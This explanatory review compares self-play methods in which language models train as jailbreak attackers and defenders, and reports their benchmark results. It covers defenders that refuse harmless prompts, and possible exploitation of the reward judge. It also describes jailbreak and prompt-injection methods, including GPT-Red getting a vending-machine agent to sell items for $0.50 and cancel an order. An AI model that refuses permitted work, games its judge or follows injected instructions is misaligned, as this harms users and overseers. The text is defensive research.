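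Qwen2.5-14B's attack success rate fell from 16.9% to 8.0% on disguised harmful prompts from the benchmark WildGuardTest, and from 74.2% to 37.2% on those from WildJailbreak. The model still answered 96.9% of disguised harmless prompts, down from 99.2%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.9% to 38.1%. The improvement is large, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. WildJailbreak is also the less independent test because the training seeds came from the same dataset, although training used its plain requests and the test uses its disguised ones.

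In the abstract, Liu and colleagues report a larger figure, an improvement of up to 95% in the safety of already aligned models. This matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where the ASR fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from the same benchmark, it fell from 23.7% to 9.4%, a reduction of 60%. Averaged over nine measures of how a model handles harmful prompts, the relative improvement for the four aligned models was between 33% and 45%. Jaques's description of the procedure as 95% safer than standard training therefore presents the best result as typical.

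Qwen2.5-14B retained its general knowledge, scoring 78.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, both before and after the training. But it became less precise at following instructions, as did Llama. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 80.4% to 74.3% for Qwen and from 77.3% to 69.3% for Llama.

The benchmarks above use stored prompts, which cannot adapt to the model under test. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran three attack methods against the Qwen models. In PAIR, an attacking model reads the target's replies and keeps rewriting its prompt. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by combining and mutating the ones that work best. X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after training.

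| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

The defenders improved in every case, but they remained weak against X-Teaming. That test used only 50 harmful behaviours, and the number of successful attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38 to 33. Self-play gave the defenders no practice with multi-turn attacks like these, because each training exchange was one prompt and one reply. The table has no column for a model trained only as a defender, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from self-play.

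The adaptive tests do help address another concern, that the defender has only learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes, because other judges scored these attacks and the ASR still fell. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. Its ASR on WildGuardTest was 15.6%, compared with 17.9% for the model trained with WildGuard. If the WildGuard-trained model's score had depended on exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, the model trained with Qwen3Guard should have had the higher ASR. However, the model trained with Qwen3Guard also answered slightly fewer harmless prompts.

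Two other defences, LLM-LAT and CircuitBreaker, act on a model's internal activations. On Llama, LLM-LAT cut the attack success rate on HarmBench's disguised prompts to 2.3%, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, down from 92.4%. CircuitBreaker kept Llama useful and had a lower attack success rate than self-play on HarmBench (10.5% against 13.8%), but a higher one on WildJailbreak (31.2% against 19.2%). On Qwen2.5-7B, CircuitBreaker changed almost nothing. Self-play worked on both model families with the same settings, which is a practical advantage even where another method scores better.

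### What the evolving attacker adds

To test whether the attacker matters, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of each model only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows the ASR of each approach, in per cent, on disguised harmful prompts. Both approaches include supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | WildGuardTest, defender-only | WildGuardTest, self-play | WildJailbreak, defender-only | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender-only | HarmBench, self-play |
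|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.0 | 24.5 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.2 | 8.0 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 9.4 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 25.1 | 13.8 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 22.1 |

Self-play did better than defender-only training on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak for all five models. The gain was largest for the abliterated Llama, but part of it came from refusing more. With self-play, that model answered 80.6% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 89.4% with defender-only training. The smallest and largest Qwen models each did better with self-play on eight of the paper's twelve measures, but both answered slightly fewer harmless prompts.

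The standard Llama model gives the weakest support. Its ASR on WildGuardTest fell only from 10.2% to 9.4%, and on HarmBench the defender-only version was slightly safer. Across the nine measures of how the model handles harmful prompts, self-play was better on two, level on one and worse on six, mostly by small margins. It also did slightly worse on harmless prompts and on AlpacaEval 2. Llama may be a hard case for self-play because it refused about a quarter of its tasks as attacker.

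Liu and colleagues call their baseline training on static attacks, but the prompts they describe are plain, undisguised requests from WildJailbreak. Their self-play runs therefore add two things to the baseline, disguised prompts and an attacker that adapts to the defender. Some of the gain in the table may come from seeing any disguised prompts at all. They did not train a defender on a stored collection of jailbreaks, which would have separated the two effects.

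The training curves suggest that an adapting attacker has some value. The defender-only models quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness on their training prompts, which left them little more to learn. In self-play, the defender started out worse but kept improving as the attacker changed its prompts, so the training signal lasted longer.

A simpler version of self-play is sometimes safer than the full method. For Qwen2.5-14B, a version with neither hidden reasoning nor fine-tuning had a lower ASR on WildGuardTest (4.7% against 8.0%) and WildJailbreak (30.8% against 37.2%). It answered 94.8% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 96.9% for the full method, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was almost the same. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap on WildGuardTest was wider (10.3% against 24.5%).

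The same simplification led to severe over-refusal on the standard Llama model, as it did on the abliterated copy. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildGuardTest dropped to 0.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method. Leaving out the reasoning step might be reasonable when training a Qwen model, but Llama would need it or some other protection against over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-14B, the fine-tuning seems to account for most of the lost safety, because the version with reasoning but without fine-tuning had ASRs of 5.4% and 27.2%.

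Self-play without fine-tuning took 44 to 48% longer than defender-only training, about as expected, since the attacker's turns add 50% more training samples. With fine-tuning included, the two methods took almost the same time on Llama (about three and a half hours), and self-play took 15% longer on Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a second role to one model therefore required modest extra training time and no extra GPU memory. Liu and colleagues did not run a version with two models, so they inferred the saving over that design instead of measuring it.

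### How varied the attacks become

If a changing defender forces the attacker to keep searching, self-play should produce more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking about 250 attacks from the end of each kind of training run, all written from the same seeds. They then used GPT-4o to assign each attack to one of 35 published tactics.

The attacker with a fixed target used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed narrative context, for 86.3% of its attacks. The most common tactic in self-play, playing the request down with milder wording, made up 29.8%. To summarise the whole distribution, Liu and his co-workers used its entropy,

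$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. The quantity $2^H$ is then an effective number of tactics. It equals 5 for an attacker that divides its attempts evenly among five tactics, and 1 for an attacker that uses only one. Self-play had an entropy of 2.20, or 4.6 effective tactics, and attacker-only training had 0.90, or 1.9.

This is the strongest evidence for the moving-target argument. It also agrees with the earlier experiment by Perez and colleagues, whose attacker repeatedly asked a fixed target about being invisible. But five tactics account for 99% of the self-play attacks, so the other 30 in the list hardly appear. The attacker is less repetitive, but still far from the full coverage that Jaques hopes for.

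On a second measure, which compares the meanings of the attacks, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than attacks from attacker-only training. On a similar measure, however, they were only 3.7% more diverse than attacks by the abliterated Llama before training. Self-play therefore seems mainly to preserve the variety the model already had, while training against a fixed target reduces it.

The claim that self-play finds new kinds of attack has weaker support. It rests partly on perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. In the main text, Liu and colleagues report that the original model's perplexity is 8.62 on attacks from attacker-only training and 24.74 on attacks from self-play. In the appendix, however, they give 8.62 for attacks written by the original model itself and no value for attacker-only training.

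If the appendix is right, the increase in perplexity shows much less. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity under that model, so almost any training that changes its style will raise the perplexity. Odd wording raises it too. In one example, the attacker turns a plain question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge into one about a "cryptic prophecy" behind the Cambodian civil war. That rewrite would presumably have higher perplexity under the original model, but it isn't a new jailbreak method.

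### Safety Self-Play's comparison with two models

Self-RedTeam's experiments show that training both roles usually gives better defenders and more varied attacks than training one role against something fixed. They do not measure the value of sharing weights, because none of the runs trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights against each other. Wang and colleagues included such a run in their Safety Self-Play experiments.

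Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained with Safety Self-Play and tested against six attack methods. Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate (ASR) across the six fell from 77.7% without a defence to 2.0%. Safety Self-Play had the lowest ASR of the ten defences compared in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and attack. It did worst, relative to the others, on SAA, an attack that adapts a jailbreak template to its target, where at least one other defence beat it on all four models.

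These ASRs are far lower than Self-RedTeam's, but the two sets of results are not comparable because Wang and colleagues used different attacks and a different judge. They also scored the final test on the same 1-to-5 scale that set the training rewards, so a defender that had learned to exploit the judge could also do well on the test.

Models trained with Safety Self-Play also lost more general ability than those trained with Self-RedTeam. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. Safety Self-Play has no equivalent of the supervised fine-tuning that Self-RedTeam uses to protect ordinary answers, which may explain part of the difference.

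The two-model version splits the attacker and defender into independent models that still play against each other and learn together. Another version uses a single model without replay of past failures. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the six attacks.

| Model | No defence | Two models | One model, no replay | One model, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
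| Vicuna-7B | 81.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.4 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-3-8B | 74.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The full method, which uses one model, had a lower attack success rate than the two-model version in all 24 combinations of model and attack, by between 2.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This is direct evidence for a shared policy, and a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the reduction came from training two models together, which lowered the rate from 77.7% to 6.2%. Sharing the weights lowered it by another 4.2 points, eliminating about two thirds of the attacks that still succeeded.

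Wang and colleagues report inconsistent ASRs for the full method on Vicuna against SAA, 10.1% in the ablation and 5.1% in the main results, so one figure needs correcting. The shared policy has a lower ASR than two separate models with either figure. They also describe the full method as the best version throughout, although choosing the replayed cases at random gave a slightly lower ASR in 4 of the 24 combinations. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little here, but the gap between one model and two is much larger.

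The larger doubt is whether sharing caused the gap. A shared model learns from the updates for both roles, while a separate defender learns only from its own. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they gave the separate defender extra training to make up for this. Sharing might help because learning to write attacks helps a model recognise them, but the extra updates alone could produce the same result.

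The shared model might also have refused more, since Safety Self-Play has no penalty for blanket refusal. Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal for the full method but not for the two-model version, so we cannot tell whether the shared model recognised more attacks or refused more requests of all kinds.

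## The case for separate attackers and defenders

Researchers who separate the roles accept the main idea of Self-RedTeam, that attacker and defender should learn against each other, but reject the shared weights. They argue that the same parameters should not be trained toward opposed goals. An attacker may also need a different starting model, different tools or a different reward. A developer may not want to release a model trained to attack.

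### The objections to a shared policy

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that in safety training, sharing one model between attacker and defender entangles their objectives, lets gradients leak from one role into the other, and biases the search for attacks. The attacker might even settle on refusing to write attacks. The paper accepts that one model can sensibly both set and solve mathematics problems, because those two roles serve the same end. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient conflicts as inevitable when one set of weights serves both attack and defence. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) develops the objection mathematically and argues that shared weights stop attacks from putting pressure on the defender.

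Attackers that refuse to write attacks are a real problem, though self-play does not necessarily cause it. Separating the roles has a clear practical advantage because the attacker and defender can start from different models. With a shared policy, Liu and colleagues had to choose between the standard Llama-3.1-8B, which often refuses to write attacks, and the abliterated copy, which writes them readily but starts out as a poor defender. Paulus and colleagues used the abliterated copy as the attacker and the standard model as the defender. The advantage matters less for Qwen2.5-7B, which Paulus and colleagues used in both roles.

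Paulus and colleagues also claim that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. This claim is too strong, because disguising a request for dangerous instructions is a different task from supplying them, and Self-RedTeam's defenders became harder to jailbreak while they learned to attack. A weaker but more convincing claim is that anyone who has a shared-policy model can give it the attacker's instructions and use it against other models. In its announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI cites this kind of misuse as the reason for keeping its trained attacker separate from the models it deploys.

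### A different reward for the attacker

In AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker and the defender are two full models that train at the same time. The attacker is given a seed prompt, is told whether it is harmful, and writes two versions of it. The defender writes two answers to each version. For each version, a judge picks the answer that is better for the defender. It then compares the two attacks using those answers, so an attack gets credit only for what it achieves against the stronger of the defender's two replies.

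The defender should deflect a harmful seed by offering safe information on a related subject, and comply with a harmless one. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's goal would be the opposite of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues instead swap the two goals, so the attacker's goal is compliance on harmful seeds and deflection on harmless ones.

| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal if zero-sum | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
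|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Any poor deflection | A compliant answer |
| Harmless | Comply | Any poor compliance | A deflection |

A zero-sum attacker wins by making the defender produce gibberish, whatever the seed, because gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. With swapped goals, gibberish earns the attacker little, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse.

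This objection only partly applies to Self-RedTeam. Suppose WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and does not count it as a refusal. With both game terms set to 1, the attacker scores 0 when the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a successful jailbreak. When the defender answers a harmless prompt with gibberish, the attacker scores −2, the same as for a good answer. The attacker therefore has some incentive to provoke gibberish, but a stronger one to find real jailbreaks. Swapping the goals also does not require two models, because a shared policy can be trained with a different reward for each role.

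AdvGame's judge compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Paulus and colleagues expect comparisons to be more reliable, because a judge's scores can mean different things in different contexts. The main version of the method learns from the comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$ above its value under the reference model. If $y_w$ wins the comparison and $y_l$ loses, the defender's loss is

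$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]}\right).$$

The loss falls as the defender makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than they are under the reference model. At the start, when the defender equals the reference model, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.626. The attacker has a loss of the same form for its two versions of the seed. If only one version keeps the seed's meaning, that version wins automatically.

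The prompts and answers come from models that use a moving average of the recent weights of the models in training, which smooths out sudden changes. This works with DPO because DPO can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote.

Paulus and colleagues removed these features one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, on disguised harmful prompts.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
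|---|---|---|
| Full method (DPO) | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 |

Training the attacker helped, but the judge and the moving average mattered more. Paulus and colleagues conclude that their ablations established the importance of training a separate attacker "without parameter sharing". The relevant ablation stopped the attacker from improving but kept it separate from the defender, so it supports training the attacker but does not test separation. Another variant kept the two models and the swapped goals but learned from numerical scores with GRPO, a policy gradient method. Its ASRs were 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, and its training was unstable. Separate weights are therefore not enough to produce AdvGame's best results.

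The method takes a lot of compute. Each run used 16 H200 GPUs for up to 48 hours, whereas Self-RedTeam needs four H200s for two to four hours. In return, developers get an attacker they can use on other models. With ten attempts per request, it jailbroke the original Qwen2.5-7B on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, more than PAIR (45.0%) or TAP, a related tree-search method (48.8%). Against Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker trained for that model succeeded on 34.4% of requests, fewer than either PAIR or TAP.

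### Teaching the attacker before the game

Wen and colleagues' MAGIC also uses two fully trained models. Its attacker first learns from examples, partly because models such as Llama-3.1-8B often refuse to rewrite harmful requests. The examples come from SorryBench, a benchmark with 440 plain harmful requests and 8,800 versions disguised using 20 strategies, such as role-play and persuasion. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the reasoning that leads from each plain request to its disguised version. The attacker also learns from 20,000 harmless prompts that another model rewrote to look suspicious. A shared policy could train on the same data, but that would also change the defender.

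The two models then take turns training. While the defender trains, the frozen attacker writes one attack for each seed and the defender writes a group of answers to it. While the attacker trains, it writes a group of attacks on one seed and the frozen defender answers each of them once. MAGIC updates the models with GRPO, which normalises rewards much as Self-RedTeam does, but within each group of outputs instead of across the whole batch. Each attack is therefore compared only with others on the same seed, which cancels out the seed's difficulty. In Self-RedTeam, an ordinary attack could get a high normalised reward because its seed was easy.

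Wen and colleagues train the attacker and defender in alternating phases because the defender moves second and can read the attack before it answers. The defender should therefore give the best reply to every possible prompt, and the attacker should plan for those replies. This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which the alternating phases approximate. Wen and colleagues prove a safety theorem for the equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable, so AdvGame updates both models in every step.

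MAGIC's defender reward has a harm term and a refusal term like those in Self-RedTeam. The attacker receives the negative of both, plus a bonus for correct format. The refusal term depends on whether the seed prompt was harmful, not on how a classifier labels the rewritten prompt, so the defender isn't penalized for refusing a harmful prompt that has been disguised well enough to fool the classifier.

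But the reward as Wen and colleagues write it has no term for staying faithful to the seed. Suppose the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless prompt and the defender answers it safely. With both terms set to 1, each player gets 0. That is better for the attacker than the −2 it would get for a refused attack. The defender would have earned +2 by refusing, so it learns to refuse harmless prompts. Only the attacker's earlier training, its instructions and the KL penalty discourage it from turning harmful seeds into harmless prompts.

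The roles also differ in that only the attacker reasons before it writes. In a version where the defender reasoned too, it answered only 70.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Self-RedTeam could also limit reasoning to the attacker without separating the weights, since its roles already have different templates.

Two further experiments on Qwen2.5-7B show what the prepared attacker contributes. The table gives results in per cent.

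| Attacker | ASR, WildJailbreak | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared and learning (full method) | 19.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| Prepared, then frozen | 12.7 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Base model, without preparation | 8.0 | 88.8 | 28.2 |

The full method had the highest ASR of the three, but it refused the fewest harmless prompts on XSTest and its general answers remained the best. On these measures, an attacker that was trained beforehand and kept learning mostly prevented excessive caution. Wen and colleagues also saw the attacker combine strategies it had learned separately, such as role-play and translation into French. They warn that what it discovers depends heavily on its initial training and on model size.

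### Training the judge as well

In Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC, the judge stays fixed while the players learn, so they have time to find its mistakes. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also train the judge, as a third role called the evaluator. They describe the framework as unified, but the attacker, defender and evaluator are separate copies of the same Qwen3 model and do not share weights. They leave open whether one model could play all three roles. They expect a trade-off, because attack training would probably make the model less safe and defense training would probably weaken its attacks, but they did not test this.

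Training starts from 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacker gets an example of one of nine ways to disguise a request, which makes 1,800 starting prompts. The attacker, the defender and the evaluator then train one after another, and the cycle repeats.

In TriPlay-RL, an evaluator sorts the defender's responses into three classes, and the defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a simple refusal and +1 for safe, useful guidance. Because useful guidance always earns more than refusal, this reward discourages blanket refusal even though all the seed prompts are harmful. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, refusing a harmful prompt earns the maximum, and in Safety Self-Play a refusal earns as much as a helpful redirection.

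The game alone cannot train the evaluator, so several other safety models vote on whether each response is safe, and another group of models judges whether it is useful. The evaluator's accuracy depended strongly on its size. On a test set of 3,000 responses, training raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter evaluator from 97.0% to 98.2%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter evaluator from 54.9% to 64.3%, so the smaller one still misclassified more than a third of the responses. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop can amplify such errors.

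The attacker earns rewards for breaking several defender models and for preserving the original request. It loses reward if a new attack resembles its earlier successes. To see what keeps the attacks varied, Tan and colleagues removed this penalty, stopped training the other two roles, or did both. Their diversity score is close to 0 when the attacks are nearly identical. The last two columns give the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, against a weakly defended model and a better-defended one.

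| Attacker's training | Diversity | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roles learn, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| All roles learn, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Only the attacker learns, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Only the attacker learns, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

An attacker that trained alone without a penalty wrote almost the same attack every time. It nearly always beat the weak model but almost never the stronger one. Opponents that also learned increased the variety of attacks more than the explicit penalty. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a shared policy, so the benefit seems to come from opponents that keep changing, whether or not they share the attacker's weights.

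### Two adapters on one frozen model

AdvGame and MAGIC train two full models and TriPlay-RL trains three, which gives up the memory saving that makes a shared policy attractive. La Malfa and colleagues propose a middle course, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). They accept that sharing parameters makes training more stable, so they keep one base model for both roles but freeze it. Each role then trains its own LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ in the base model, the attacker and defender use

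$$W_A = W + B_A C_A, \qquad W_D = W + B_D C_D,$$

where the $B$ and $C$ matrices are long and thin. The rank is the length of their short side. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million entries. An adapter of rank 32 replaces changes to all of them with two matrices of 2,048 by 32, which have 131,072 entries together, or about 3% as many.

Each player's reward changes only that player's adapter, so the attacker and defender influence each other only through the prompts and answers they exchange. Otherwise La Malfa and colleagues stay close to Self-RedTeam, adapting its code and using the same role instructions, judge and kind of policy gradient update. Separate adapters also let them set different learning rates, and they set the defender's to three times the attacker's.

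The table shows how many parameters ABS adds to each Qwen2.5 model, with the share of the base model in brackets, and how long 100 training steps take on three H200 GPUs.

| Base model | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Time at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50 million (1.7%) | 100 million (3.3%) | 1.7–1.9 hours |
| 7B | 80 million (1.1%) | 160 million (2.3%) | 3.1–3.2 hours |
| 14B | 125 million (0.9%) | 250 million (1.8%) | 4.7–5.3 hours |

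La Malfa and colleagues claim up to 100 times greater parameter efficiency than full fine-tuning. That figure fits the 14-billion-parameter model at rank 16, but at rank 32 the factor is closer to 56. Total memory falls by less than either figure because the GPUs still hold the frozen model and its intermediate results. The method saves memory more than time. Their 100-step run takes five hours on three GPUs, or 15 GPU-hours, while a 200-step Self-RedTeam run takes between 8 and 16 GPU-hours.

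ABS training sometimes collapses. With rank 32, the 7-billion-parameter defender improved at first, and its ASR on HarmBench's disguised prompts fell from the base model's 23.4% to 19.4% at step 50. By step 100 the ASR was 98.4%, and the model answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Collapsed models typically output rows of exclamation marks. This output is useless, so the ASR is probably so high because the test counts anything that is not a refusal as a successful attack. With rank 16, the same base model trained for 100 steps without collapsing. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that larger models need careful tuning, so a developer would have to monitor training and keep earlier checkpoints.

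Small adapters may also limit the attacker. The 3-billion-parameter version sometimes left phrases such as "original prompt" in its attacks. La Malfa and colleagues suspect that an adapter of this size has too little capacity to separate its instructions from the text it has to write.

Releasing the defender is simple, because the developer can ship the base model with the defender's adapter and keep the attacker's adapter private. But both roles use the same frozen base model, so they start with the same blind spots. ABS therefore retains Liu and colleagues' idea that a model should search for its own weaknesses, but keeps each role's updates separate.

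### A private attacker and many defenders

OpenAI has used separate roles on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. GPT-Red mostly learned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where a model will read them. In the indirect form, the instructions sit in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for a user, who is the victim of the attack. Jailbreaks differ because the user is the attacker. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on them, so its results are only indirect evidence about jailbreak defence.

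Each exchange starts with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching the web or editing code. The training system picks a defender, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker, GPT-Red, can write and run programs in a terminal and test drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks give an attack no reward if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider could not reach. The system then inserts the attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task. These rewards are usually not zero-sum. If the defender ignores the attack but fails at its task, neither model may earn a reward, so the defender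 can't do well by refusing to work.

Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. It succeeded much more often when it could revise each draft based on the last result than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker's weights did not change, so the gain came entirely from this feedback. A shared policy could use the same feedback in its attacker role, but each exchange would then take more compute.

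The number of defenders mattered too. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders that resist different tactics. Suppose tactic X works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% on another, tactic Y does the reverse, and tactic Z works 60% of the time on both. Against the first defender alone, the attacker can use X every time and never learn anything else. If it meets both equally often, always using X succeeds 50% of the time and always using Z succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker that first works out which defender it faces can reach 90%.

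They tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. Because the defenders never changed, the variety in its attacks came from the differences between them. This qualifies the argument for Self-RedTeam, whose attacker faces only one defender at a time. Training against a changing defender helped Self-RedTeam, but in OpenAI's early experiments it was often not enough.

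Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed target. It became good at breaking that target but did worse against defenders it had not trained against, and it was more likely to repeat itself. They give no figures, but the result agrees with the collapse in Tan and colleagues' experiment and with the repetitive attacks that Liu and colleagues got from training against a fixed target. All of these experiments compared a fixed defender with one that also learned, and none compared shared with separate weights.

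GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from being able to test attacks on the target, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

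OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. In a held-out exercise based on the same competition, GPT-Red's ASR was below 4% against GPT-5.6 and higher against each earlier model tested. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. Its success rate fell to between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the category, on a harder set that included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task GPT-5.6 had not seen in training. OpenAI says that the training did not affect normal capabilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

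These results show that the programme as a whole worked, but they do not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in other ways, and earlier models had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In the exercise that produced the 4% figure, the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had trained on attacks from the same attacker. An attacker that uses different methods might do better.

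Most of GPT-Red's lessons do not depend on separate weights. A shared-policy system could use the same amount of compute, the same query tool and the same wide range of tasks. Training against many different defenders requires models other than the attacker, but a shared policy could play against those models as well as itself. Starting the attacker from the strongest model available is easier with separate weights, particularly when the defender is smaller, as it was in some of OpenAI's controlled experiments.

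Only the security argument strictly requires separation. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks without being rewarded for writing them, so OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 while keeping GPT-Red in-house. Even if sharing weights produced the best defenders, a developer might choose not to release a model it had trained to attack other models.

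## What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. Wen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for MAGIC, which uses two separate models. Neither proof depends on whether the players share weights, so the theorems don't show which design is better. For both designs, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, which no benchmark can do. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the game scores each response and defines "safe".

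### The theorem and its proof

The game in the theorem is simpler than the one Self-RedTeam uses. The attacker sends a prompt $y_A$, the defender responds with $y_D$, and a reward model scores the exchange $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. A refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt, because it is safe but not useful. La Malfa and colleagues, who restate the game to criticise it, specify that an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0.

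Theorem 1 says that if $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then

$$r\big(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two players are in equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x$. The attacker could send $x$ every time, which would give the defender a score of −1. Since the attacker is already doing as well as it can, the defender's equilibrium score must also be −1. But the defender could score 0 against any prompt by refusing everything. It could therefore improve its score while the attacker's strategy stayed the same, so the players were not in equilibrium.

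In symbols, let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the defender's average score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the strategy of always refusing. Then

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; r\big(x, \pi_D^*(x)\big) \;<\; 0 \;=\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker cannot gain by switching to $x$, and the last because the defender cannot gain by switching to refusal. Together they imply that a number is smaller than itself, which is impossible.

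The argument uses the always-refusing strategy only as a fallback. The equilibrium defender must do at least as well as a defender that always refuses, but it need not refuse often itself.

### What the proof assumes

The defender has a safe fallback only if refusing never scores below zero. The two-by-two jailbreak game used earlier to explain equilibria doesn't meet this condition, because the defender scores −1 for refusing a harmless request. Even at equilibrium, the defender in that game complies with one harmful request in three.

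Unsafe answers must always score below zero. Otherwise a score of zero or more would not show that an answer is safe.

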